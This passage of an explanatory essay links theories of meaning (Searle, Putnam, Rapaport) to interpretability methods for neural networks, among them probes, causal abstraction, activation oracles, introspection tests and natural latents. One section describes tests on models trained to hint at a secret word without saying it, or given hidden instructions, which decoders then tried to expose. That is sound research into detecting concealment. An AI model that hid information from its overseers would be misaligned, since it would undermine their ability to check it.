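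Johnson-Laird replied to Fodor in *What's Wrong with Grandma's Guide to Procedural Semantics*, and Fodor responded with *In Reply to Philip Johnson-Laird* (1979). Johnson-Laird can say that his theory explains how people process sentences, and that such an explanation can succeed without an account of reference. This is a good defence of the claim that the first relation can be studied separately, but it gives up the claim that the first relation is sufficient for meaning. He can also say that a listener can check "the kettle is boiling" by looking, but looking only adds a second internal model, a perceptual one. Johnson-Laird later adopted the philosopher Charles Peirce's view that some signs represent things by sharing their structure. *Mental models and meaning* (Fowler, 2015) concludes that this change answers the old objections but is inconsistent and conflicts with other parts of the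 theory.

### The Chinese Room and the dictionary

John Searle published his Chinese Room argument in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, follows the rules and passes out other shapes, which Chinese readers take to be sensible answers.

1. The man does everything that a computer running the program would do.
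2. The man does not understand Chinese.
3. If running the program were enough for understanding Chinese, the man would understand it.
4. So running the program is not enough.

Defenders of AI usually attack step 3. They say the man is only one part of the system, and the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. This reply assumes that if something inside a man understands Chinese, he does too. That is plausible for ordinary people, but critics don't accept it for someone as unusual as a man who has memorised an entire program for conversation.

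People sometimes cite the Chinese Room as proof that an internal model needs a connection to the world, but Searle also denied that such a connection would be enough for understanding. When critics suggested giving the program a robot's cameras and motors, he answered that the cameras would only send more symbols into the room. If he is right, adding the second relation does not produce understanding either, so his argument can't support the view that a camera would solve the problem.

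In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Stevan Harnad imagines someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads to more words she doesn't understand. Harnad proposes connecting some basic symbols to the world through the ability to recognise things by sight or another sense. A system that can recognise horses and stripes could then learn from a description that a zebra is a horse with stripes.

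The dictionary learner can't understand the words, but the example supports Harnad's wider conclusion only if every purely internal system is like her dictionary. A system might also contain images, records of its actions and expectations about what will happen next. Harnad's example doesn't settle whether linking words to such states would be enough for understanding them, though Rapaport thinks it would.

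### Cassie

Rapaport works with a computational agent called Cassie, whose "mind" is a network of nodes joined by labelled links. Suppose another agent, Oscar, tells Cassie that something is round. The program adds a node for the thing and links it to the node for roundness, which is linked to the word "round". If Oscar then says that round things have curved surfaces, the program stores this as a rule and can infer that the thing has one. Rapaport holds that the meaning of "round" for Cassie is the position of its node in the network, and that the more links the node has, the better Cassie understands the word.

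This is how Rapaport answers Searle. A patient can carry a message from his doctor to his dentist without understanding it, because he can't link it to anything else he knows. A fax machine also transmits text without understanding it, but Rapaport thinks it might be intelligent if it linked the text to a large store of knowledge. He complains that Searle never says enough about the rulebook to show whether the room makes such links. He answers Harnad similarly. In his view, a chess player understands "bishop" by linking the word to her own internal representation of a piece of wood with a certain shape, and she needs no further link to the wood itself. An actual piece of wood may have caused the representation, but he regards the cause as irrelevant to what the word means to her.

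Rapaport supports this view with a remark by Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, who suggested that if someone replaced every name in a huge knowledge base with a code such as G001, people could work out the original names. But they say we would do this "using our knowledge of the world". A reader who can already connect "elephant" with elephants can find the code that behaves like it. This doesn't show that the codes would be about elephants if nobody had such knowledge. *The “Fodor”-FODOR fallacy bites back* defends explaining words through their links to other words and points to the practical success of such systems, but it also says that meaning depends on how whole structures relate "to the world as a whole". That is still a relation to the world, although it holds for the whole network rather than for each word.

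Rapaport's main argument is that reference cannot help Cassie because Cassie has no access to it. The program can use only its own nodes. Oscar may say that Cassie's word "round" refers to a certain ball, but he is only linking his representation of the word to his representation of the ball. Rapaport therefore replaces truth conditions with "belief" conditions. Cassie should believe "Lucy pets a dog" if the program believes of one thing that its name is Lucy, of another that it is a dog, and that the first is petting the second.

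These conditions are not a full substitute. If Cassie has wrongly classified a fox as a dog, they hold even though the sentence is false. Rapaport might reply that "false" only expresses Oscar's disagreement, since he thinks that Oscar calling a sentence true just means that Oscar believes it too. But Oscar can sensibly say "some of my beliefs are probably not true", which would be a contradiction if calling a belief true only meant endorsing it.

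In an example from the philosopher Barry Loewer, Arabella looks out of the window and says "Es schneit". Barbarella, who knows German and trusts her, concludes that it is snowing. Loewer thinks that Barbarella relies on the sentence's truth condition. Rapaport says that she only needs to build a representation of what Arabella said and follow a rule to believe reliable speakers. This seems a good description of what happens in Barbarella's head, but the rule is a good one only because what reliable speakers say is usually true. Rapaport accepts that truth can justify such rules from outside, but says that it plays no part in how they operate. He suggests that if truth-conditional semantics only means accepting a shared world, other speakers and the need to adjust to both, he and his opponents may just be using words differently. His case that the first relation is enough for meaning is therefore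 strongest as an account of how an agent processes language, and weakest when someone wants to learn about the world from the agent.

### Same inside, different outside

In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Hilary Putnam imagines Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is XYZ, a chemical that looks and tastes like water but isn't H₂O. In 1750, nobody on either planet could tell the two liquids apart. A woman on Earth and her double on Twin Earth have matching internal states and draw the same inferences about "water". Putnam holds that the woman on Earth refers to H₂O, while her double refers to XYZ. If so, their internal states don't determine what they refer to. Putnam also holds that meaning determines reference, so he concludes that their internal states don't determine meaning either.

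One objection is that human bodies contain water, so the two women can't be exact duplicates. This hardly matters, because the argument also works with a substance that bodies don't contain. A more serious objection is that in 1750 the word "water" might have covered any liquid of that sort, just as "jade" covers two different minerals. If so, both women referred to both liquids.

The camera system avoids the dispute about chemistry and "water". Suppose an engineer installs two identical copies with normal cameras above separate strips, each with a red box at 2 and a blue box at 5. Both copies store (2, 5). If someone swaps the boxes on one strip before the cameras update, only the copy above that strip is wrong. The two copies were in the same internal state, but their states were about different boxes and had different truth conditions. So Putnam was right that a system's internal state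 doesn't determine reference.

His further conclusion depends on the claim that meaning determines reference, which a defender of sufficiency can reject. Two people who say "I am hungry" refer to different people, yet in a sense they mean the same thing. The defender can say that the two copies of the camera system mean the same thing by "the red box" in a similar sense. The first relation would then be enough for a kind of meaning, but not a kind that determines which box a state is about.

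### Two factors

Block (1986) accepts that an expression has both sorts of meaning: its conceptual role, which is how it functions in perception, reasoning and action, and what it refers to and when it is true. Putnam's two women share the conceptual role of "water" but differ in its reference. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but have different conceptual roles for someone who doesn't know that. Block presents his theory as a version of functionalism, the view that what makes something a mental state is the job it does. His first requirement for a theory of meaning is that it explain how meaning relates to reference and truth.

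A theory that dropped the role would also lose some distinctions in meaning. Lewis treats part of a sentence's meaning as a function that gives its truth value in every possible situation. He notes that all tautologies share one such function, because they are true in every situation, but that it would be absurd to say they all have the same meaning. Internal procedures allow finer distinctions because, as Suppes (1979) observes in *Procedural Semantics*, there is ordinarily no limit to the number of procedures for computing a single function.

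Having two factors raises the question of what connects them. Fodor and Ernest Lepore asked what would stop an expression from having the role of "four is a prime number" and the truth condition of "water is wet". Nothing would if the factors are independent, so someone could reason with the expression as if it were about arithmetic even though its truth depended on whether water is wet. The role and the truth condition would then not seem to be two parts of one meaning.

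Block answers that an expression's role helps determine which kind of reference it has. If historians discovered that Aristotle hadn't written the books credited to him, speakers would still use "Aristotle" for the same man. This habit is part of the name's role, and it makes the reference depend on the name's history rather than on a description such as "the author of the *Metaphysics*". So the role indicates what sort of fact fixes the reference, but the fact itself depends on the world. This makes the mixture of arithmetic and water much less likely, but it doesn't settle the case of the mirrored camera, where both candidates for the second relation concern the positions of the same boxes.

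Fodor faced the same problem in his later work, where he rejected conceptual role as a theory of meaning and held that content is information, which is a relation between the brain and the world. In *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, Brook and Stainton (1997) ask whether computational processes could "correctly 'track'" content of this kind, though they don't claim that Fodor's project has failed. The difficulty is that computation responds only to the form of a symbol, so something else has to explain why differences in form usually match differences in content. Part of Fodor's answer was that the mismatches philosophers imagine are rare in the actual world. That may be reassuring about people, who don't encounter XYZ, but it is less so about a machine, because an engineer can quickly reverse its camera.

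### What an interpreter may claim

Suppose an AI system manages the stock in a warehouse, and a researcher finds an internal state that goes with the sentence "shelf 12 is empty". She has shown that the sentence produces the state, that the state makes the system order more stock, and that forcing the state on makes the system answer "none left". She may report all of this. She may also say that the state conflicts with the one for "shelf 12 is full", and predict what the system will do when both occur. In Field's terms, she has described how the system stores and uses an inner sentence.

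The researcher has not yet shown that the system knows that shelf 12 is empty, because it can know this only if the shelf *is* empty. She also cannot say that the system is mistaken until she has said what would make its internal state correct. The state might stand for the shelf itself or for the shelf's entry in the stock database, and the two usually agree. But if a thief takes the last boxes and the database still lists them, the shelf is empty and the state stays off. If the state stands for the shelf, the system has made an error, whereas if it stands for the database entry, the state is accurate and the error is in the database. Her experiments would have the same results either way.

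She can still make conditional claims, such as that if the state stands for the shelf, ordering more stock when the state is on is a sensible response to an empty shelf. She can also say what the state "means" in Rapaport's sense, as long as she makes clear that she is describing its role in the system. A manager reading her report to decide whether to send a lorry is in Barbarella's position. He needs to know about the shelf, and a description of the state's role doesn't tell him whether the state is a reliable guide to the shelf.

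## Finding and testing the first relation inside a neural network

The warehouse researcher already had an internal state to discuss, but finding one is usually most of the work. Smith and Kamp could write down the first relation because they were describing rules that people had made. A neural network's internal states come from training, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs improve. To find out whether anything in the network goes with "shelf 12 is empty", a researcher has to work out which aspects of the network's activity to count as states and which expressions go with them.

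A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has one activation, a list of numbers that is often several thousand long. Researchers look for the first relation in these activations.

### Labelling features

The simplest approach is to see what makes a feature active. Many researchers begin with a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Each direction is a candidate feature. To label one, a researcher

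1. runs a large collection of texts through the model;
2. collects the passages on which the feature is most active;
3. describes what those passages have in common, or has another language model do so; and
4. checks whether the description predicts the feature's activity on new passages.

If the check succeeds, the label and the feature go together in texts of that kind. The label can still be wrong if the texts are too uniform. A feature labelled "rain" might respond to weather forecasts instead, and the researcher won't notice if every passage about rain in her collection is a forecast. The check also doesn't show that the network uses the feature.

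The features a researcher finds depend partly on how long she makes the list of directions. A short list might contain one feature for rain, while a longer one has separate features for rain in forecasts and rain in songs. Williams and colleagues point out that researchers have no principled basis for choosing between such decompositions. They question whether a network has one true decomposition, and would judge each by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention. The camera system illustrates their point. Its state is a pair of stored positions, but an engineer could equally describe it by the midpoint between the boxes and the gap from red to blue. "Red is left of blue" allows the same states under either description, namely those with a positive gap. So the first relation can stay the same when the decomposition changes, but the number of features a researcher reports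 partly reflects her settings.

Labels also tend to be words or short phrases, whereas the first relation has to cover sentences. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) points out that a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Similarly, features for "red", "blue" and "left of" might all be active whether the red box is to the left of the blue box or the other way round. Even a complete sentence would leave open whether the system treats it as a goal, a belief or a supposition.

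### Probes and control tasks

With a probe, the researcher starts from the expression. She chooses a property, such as whether a text reports rain, labels some inputs by hand, and trains a small predictor to recover her labels from the activations. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property computes

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *c*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

Here *h* is the activation and *w* is a list of weights of the same length. The product *w* · *h* multiplies each number in the activation by its weight and adds up the results, *c* is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability *p*. Training sets *w* and *c*.

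For the camera system, a probe for "red is left of blue" could use the weights (−1, 1) and the constant 0. When the stored positions are (2, 5), the total is 3 and *p* is about 0.95. When they are (5, 2), the total is −3 and *p* is about 0.05. The probe gives *p* above one half for exactly the states that the sentence allows, so it has recovered *M*("red is left of blue").

High accuracy on new inputs shows that the activations carry the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Researchers have probed networks in this way for game boards, the locations of cities and the truth of statements. But the probe may have computed the answer itself. The camera system, for example, only stores positions, and the probe does the subtraction that compares them. A larger probe can compute much more. If the activations merely recorded the words of a sentence, a big enough probe could learn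 the grammar from the researcher's labels, and the researcher might then conclude that the network had learned it.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to test whether a probe's accuracy comes from the network or from the probe's own memorisation. To test a probe that predicts parts of speech, a researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always get label 7, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. This is the control task. The network can't have learned the labels, because the researcher made them up after it was trained, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task the probe's selectivity. If two probes both score 97% on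 parts of speech, but one scores 70% on the control task and the other 95%, the first gives better evidence about the network.

Control tasks measure how much a probe can memorise, so they don't catch a probe that calculates something simple. A linear probe on the camera system would do badly on random labels and very well on "left of", even though the probe itself makes the comparison. Other researchers have proposed measuring a probe's complexity and weighing it against accuracy. According to Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, the debate about how to make this trade-off was never resolved. Probes also can't show that a network uses the information it carries, because showing that requires an intervention.

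### Swapping activations between inputs

Suppose a network receives two pairs of symbols and must output "yes" only when both pairs match or neither does. A researcher thinks it follows this algorithm: check whether the left pair matches, check whether the right pair matches, and output "yes" if the two results are the same. She tests this with two inputs.

| | Left pair matches? | Right pair matches? | Answer |
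|---|---|---|---|
| A A, B C | yes | no | no |
| D E, F F | no | yes | no |
| A A, B C, with "left pair matches?" taken from D E, F F | no | no | yes |

She runs the network on both inputs and records the part of the activation that she thinks holds the result for the left pair. She then runs the first input again, but replaces that part with its value from the second input. If she is right, the network should now answer "yes". Both original answers were "no", so the network can't produce the new answer just by copying one of them.

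Causal abstraction generalises this test. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the researcher can match its variables to parts of the network's activity so that matched interventions always lead to the same output. For inputs *x* and *x*′, a variable *v* and its matching part *s* of the network, this requires that

network(*x*, with *s* set to its value on *x*′) = algorithm(*x*, with *v* set to its value on *x*′).

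Researchers measure how nearly this holds by the percentage of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer, known as interchange intervention accuracy.

A high score is better evidence than an accurate probe because a swap has no effect if the network doesn't use the information. But the result depends on how the researcher picks out "parts" of the activity. Variables rarely have dedicated neurons, so she usually converts the activation into new coordinates first, as with the midpoint and the gap. The reversible function φ that does this is called an alignment map. She swaps some of the new coordinates between the two inputs, then converts the result back into an ordinary activation with the inverse of φ.

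In the simplest case, φ leaves the neurons as they are. A linear map can rotate the space of activations, so a variable can lie along any direction. A non-linear map can also bend and fold the space. Distributed alignment search, a method from Atticus Geiger and colleagues, trains φ to make the network's answers match the algorithm's. This makes the search practical, but it also trains φ to confirm the researcher's hypothesis.

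### When almost any algorithm fits

Sutter and colleagues prove, under five assumptions, that if φ can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task. Their theorem covers swaps in which the inserted values come from running the network on other inputs, as in the example above.

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all strings of text can.
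2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

Assumptions 2 and 3 show roughly why the result holds. If every input has its own activation, φ can identify the input from the activation, calculate the value that the algorithm's variable would have, and put that value into the coordinates that the researcher will swap. After the swap, the inverse of φ must produce an activation that leads to the algorithm's answer, and assumption 3 guarantees that one exists. All of the algorithm's computation then happens in φ. This is the same problem as with the powerful probe, except that the map can also control the network's output.

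The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that assumption 2 almost certainly holds before training for a transformer (the design behind most language models) whose numbers have unlimited precision. They concede that assumptions 2 and 3 can fail in some settings. A bigger limitation is that the theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, and a researcher with limited data might never find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore also ran experiments.

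One experiment used the matching-pairs task and a three-layer network with 16 neurons per layer. In the trained network, linear maps fitted the two-step algorithm much less well in the third layer than in the earlier ones, while non-linear maps fitted it almost perfectly in every layer. Conclusions about where the network keeps a variable can therefore depend on the type of map. In an untrained network with random weights, the most complex maps still reached over 80%. One algorithm, which copies the first symbol before working out the answer, stayed near 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small for it.

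Another experiment used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The networks were Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the larger ones learn the task. With non-linear maps, the algorithm fitted randomly initialised models of every size perfectly. The theorem doesn't cover these results, because a random network doesn't satisfy assumption 5. They are evidence against the idea that a high score reveals how a network works, since these networks had no way of solving the task.

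Sutter and colleagues accept that restricting φ blocks their result, and most researchers already restrict it to linear maps. They advise using linear maps if there is reason to think the network encodes the relevant features linearly, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. But a researcher who assumes linear encoding can't also use her results to show that the encoding is linear. Sutter and colleagues also cite strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly.

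One possible justification for linear maps is that their scores depend more on the model's training. In the largest Pythia model, these scores rose roughly in line with the model's own performance and came close to 100% only once training was complete. A non-linear map with eight layers had nearly perfect scores throughout. Sutter and colleagues find this argument appealing but say that they can't make it formal. They add that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so the maps may have learned part of the task themselves.

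Another justification comes from how networks are built. A layer starts by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so it can immediately use a feature that lies along a direction, but it would first have to decode a feature stored in a complicated non-linear way. On this view, φ should be no more powerful than the later layers that read the activation. This rules out a φ that looks up every possible input, but it allows some non-linear maps, because several layers together can do a lot of decoding.

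Researchers can also test a restriction on φ by holding back some names from training and by trying the same type of map on an untrained copy of the network, much as Hewitt and Liang use random labels. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their non-linear map failed on the new names, which suggests that it had partly memorised the old ones. If a map does well on new names and badly on the untrained copy, its success probably doesn't come from φ alone. This is much better evidence than a high score alone, though it doesn't show that no other algorithm fits.

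### Decoders that answer in words

A probe answers one question that the researcher chose in advance. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train language models to answer any question about another model's activations. The oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the researchers take an activation *v* from the model under study and add it to the oracle's own activation *h*:

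*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖.

The bars stand for a vector's length, so this formula gives the added vector the same length as *h*. The training set had about a million examples. In some, the oracle had to answer questions about a model's instructions. In others, it had to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review was positive. In the rest, it had to predict the words before or after the ones that produced the activations.

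In one test of the oracle, each model had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. Given activations from conversations that didn't contain the word, the oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On a task with hidden instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. Since the secret words weren't in the conversations, the oracle's success in naming them is good evidence that the activations carried information about them.

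An oracle's answer on an ordinary text is harder to interpret. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem called text inversion, where the oracle may reconstruct the text from the activation and then answer as any reader of the text could. If the text is "it poured in Bergen on Tuesday" and the oracle answers that the model represents rain, the oracle may have recovered the word "poured" and inferred rain on its own. It can do this because it is in effect a very large probe with a language model's knowledge of rain.

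Oracles also invent details and give answers too vague to be wrong. Bauer and colleagues reduced both problems, mainly by training the oracle on questions about a model's upcoming text that were hard to answer from the text so far, but they report that oracles still hallucinate frequently. On a secret-word task, an oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When they asked ten times and kept only answers that at least 80% of the samples agreed on, 94.3% of those answers were correct, but only 19.4% of cases had such an answer. Even after extra training on a set of narrow tasks, oracles consistently failed to beat simple linear probes. Oracles can suggest what an activation might represent when a researcher doesn't know what to look for, but she should then test the suggestion with a swap.

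### Asking the model itself

A researcher could also ask the model what is in its own activations. But a language model has been trained on many human descriptions of thoughts and can produce a plausible one whatever its activations are. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study from Anthropic, Lindsey (2025) addressed this problem by choosing a concept and inserting it into the model's activations.

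To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activation after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for other words. He then told the model that he could inject thoughts into it, added the bread vector to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. To succeed, the model had to report an injection before mentioning the concept, and then name the concept correctly. The report had to come first because the model might otherwise have inferred the injection from its own repeated mentions of bread.

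Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the best layer and strength. When he inserted nothing, Anthropic's released models produced no false alarms in 100 trials, though the true rate could be as high as about 3%. A correct report from such a model is therefore informative, but a missing report means little because the models miss most insertions. Some of the versions Anthropic had trained to refuse fewer requests had high false-alarm rates.

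A vector might also produce a "yes" by making the model more agreeable. To test this, Lindsey inserted the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was "no", and "yes" answers didn't increase. Random vectors had to be much larger to have any effect, and even then the model reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials. The wording of the question mattered a great deal. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, only 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had detected the concept.

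In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Neither model reported an injection when there was none. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4% to 54% of its coherent responses, but named the right concept in only 1% to 14%. The most common wrong guess for both models was "apple", which made up 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's.

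Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models detect that something is odd without detecting what it is. Inserting a vector for bread also makes a model more likely to say "bread", and they think this explains the correct answers. If the models had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses should often have been "cake" or "flour" rather than "apple". In another experiment, they stopped the insertion before the model began to answer, and correct naming fell sharply. The evidence for detection is also weaker than the absence of false alarms suggests. In 29% of coherent responses at one setting where the main effect was strong, Qwen also claimed to feel that it had hands, though it reported injected thoughts at a higher rate.

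These results may not carry over to Claude, but they show a weakness in using the method to find the first relation. To connect a word to a state, a researcher needs the model to name the right concept, but steering can explain that part of its report. Training might help. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a model with 7 billion adjustable numbers that learned to report inserted concepts and correctly named one, "volcano", that this training had not included. However, as with a trained probe, it is unclear how much of the model's answer comes from the training.

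### What a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for the states behind such reports without relying on the reports themselves. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the activation would, on average, affect the model's final-layer activations at the same token and at later ones. The result is a matrix

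*J* = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*t*),

where *t* is the position of the changed activation, *t*′ is the same position or a later one, and the average covers positions in 1,000 prompts. They then apply *J* to an activation and use the model's own output step to turn the result into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

scores = softmax(*W* · norm(*Jh*)).

Here *W* is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its final activation into scores for the next token, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a matrix of such effects. The labels come from the model's vocabulary and the activation's effects on output, so the researcher doesn't have to invent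 them or train a decoder. The basic lens can only find concepts that correspond to a single token.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". In the middle layers, the lens shows "spider", which is in neither the question nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became "6". In 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time. Swapping the animals took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers did. This suggests that the model works out the animal first, rather than the directions for spider and ant already containing the numbers of legs.

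Most of the activation associated with a word lies outside the lens directions. Gurnee and colleagues made concept vectors by Lindsey's method and split each into a part built from a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. They then asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and tried to change its choice. Swapping the lens part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 88% for the original lens directions and 5% for the remainder. So if a researcher treats the whole concept vector as the state for "rugby", most of that vector has little to do with the model's saying "rugby".

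The remainder may still matter for other tasks. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model answered "French" when asked what language a passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. It could also still identify a French sentence in the middle as out of place.

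The model therefore has at least two states that could correspond to the word "Spanish", one that it uses to name the language and another that it uses to write in it. A warehouse system could be similar. An engineer might find the state that makes it answer "none left" and switch that state on, but the system might still order no new stock.

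## Checking that two systems share a concept

An interpreter who labels an internal state "Spanish" is describing the model with her own concept. If the state is also active for Portuguese and Catalan, the model groups languages in a way that everyday English has no word for, and her label will mislead her about Portuguese texts. Testing more languages would expose this mistake, but she can't test everything, so it would help to know when two systems that learn about the same things must share a concept.

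### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem about shared concepts. Two agents, Alice and Bob, have learned to predict the same data, which come in two parts, *X*₁ and *X*₂, such as the left and right halves of a photograph. Each agent explains the connection between the parts with latent variables, but Alice doesn't know which variables Bob uses. She wants a guarantee that his variables determine hers, meaning that anyone who knew the values of his could work out the values of hers.

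She can have this guarantee if her variable *L* is a natural latent, which means that it meets two conditions.

1. Mediation: for anyone who knows *L*, the two parts are independent, so *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | *L*) = *P*(*X*₁ | *L*) · *P*(*X*₂ | *L*).
2. Redundancy: each part alone is enough to work out *L*, so *L* = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂.

The temperature of a gas in a closed container comes close to meeting both conditions. Any fairly large region of the gas is enough to determine the temperature. Once the temperature is known, the exact state of the molecules in one region provides almost no further information about those in a distant region.

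Three independent fair bits (coin flips recorded as 0 or 1) give an exact example. Call them *B*, *N*₁ and *N*₂, and let *X*₁ be the pair (*B*, *N*₁) and *X*₂ the pair (*B*, *N*₂). The pairs share *B*, and each also has a bit of its own.

| Candidate for *L* | Makes the parts independent? | Can be worked out from each part? |
|---|---|---|
| *B* | yes | yes |
| (*B*, *N*₁) | yes | no, because *X*₂ doesn't contain *N*₁ |
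| *N*₁ | no, because both parts still contain *B* | no |
| a constant | no | yes, trivially |

So *B* is a natural latent. Bob may use a different variable *V*, but if the parts are independent given *V*, then *V* must determine *B*. For any value of *V*, let *p* be the probability that *B* is 1 given that value. Each part contains a copy of *B*, so by independence the probability that the copy in *X*₁ is 1 while the copy in *X*₂ is 0 is *p*(1 − *p*). The copies never differ, so *p*(1 − *p*) = 0. Then *p* is 0 or 1, which means that the value of *V* determines the value of *B*.

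If Alice had chosen (*B*, *N*₁) as her variable, she would not have had this guarantee, because Bob could use *B* alone, which reveals nothing about *N*₁. Bob could always use all of *X*₁ or all of *X*₂ as his variable, since either makes the parts independent. The guarantee therefore requires Alice's variable to be a function of each part, which is the redundancy condition. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that, among variables that make the parts independent, only natural latents have the guarantee.

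Exact natural latents are rare. If each part contained a copy of *B* that was independently wrong one time in ten, neither copy would settle *B*, and no variable would meet both conditions exactly. The theorem therefore has an approximate version, which measures errors in bits. Let ε(red) be the most uncertainty about *L* that remains after someone sees one part, and let ε(med) measure how far the parts are from being independent given Bob's variable *V*. Then the uncertainty about *L* that remains for someone who knows *V* is at most

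ε(med) + 2ε(red).

Wentworth and Lorell work this out for a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips the coin 1,000 times and notes the median, that is, whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000. The two medians nearly always match, unless the coin is close to fair. Given the second batch, the uncertainty about the first median is about 0.058 bits on average, where one bit would be complete ignorance. The flips are independent given the bias, so ε(med) is 0. By the theorem, anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's median.

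### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob divide the data into the same parts and assign the same probabilities to what they will observe in those parts. They may disagree about everything else. Two people looking at the same photographs might come close to meeting this assumption, but a sighted person and a language model that receives only text don't have the same observations to predict.

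*Interoperable High Level Structures*, a set of research notes on the same mathematics, discusses colour as a hard case. Many small patches of a person's visual field are each enough to show that a car is red. So "red" is easy to share among people who can see, but it may be a less natural concept for someone blind from birth, or for an AI with other senses. The notes suggest that nouns are easier to share between systems than adjectives, because a system that failed to separate two kinds of object would have to miss many differences at once. According to the notes, the main loophole in the argument for shared concepts is that two minds' models may diverge.

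Another limitation is that determining a variable may not amount to having a concept of it. Bob's variable may be *X*₁ itself, which determines *B* only because it contains all the data in that part. Similarly, a system that merely stored the left half of every photograph would determine the colour of the car, if that half showed it. An interpreter could train a powerful probe to extract the colour, but this would be weak evidence that the system has a concept of colour.

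If Bob's variable is a natural latent too, the theorem applies in both directions, and each variable determines the other. Even so, Bob might store *B* with 0 and 1 reversed. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words go with which variables.

### Whether networks converge

Wentworth and Lorell's paper contains no experiments on neural networks. It cites *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) as evidence that networks share concepts in practice. In that paper, Minyoung Huh and colleagues claimed that networks converge on the same statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text.

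Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, they found the ten other images that a vision model placed nearest to it. They then found the ten captions that a language model placed nearest to its caption, and counted how many of the ten items were the same. For *n* items and *k* neighbours, the score is

average over items *i* of |*N*(vision, *i*) ∩ *N*(language, *i*)| / *k*,

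where *N* is the set of the *k* nearest neighbours. The score is 1 if the two models agree on every neighbour. More capable language models scored higher. But the scores were low in absolute terms. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the measurement with one vision model and one language model, they got 0.135, or between one and two neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01.

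Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways larger models can look more alike than they are. Some measures give unrelated activations a positive score, which grows with the number of dimensions in the activations. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, so their best score is likely to be higher by chance. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions among the images, recomputed the best match each time, and counted only the part of the real score above a threshold set by the shuffled scores.

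Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the similarities between all pairs of items at once. After the correction, its correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between those neighbours or on the overall layout.

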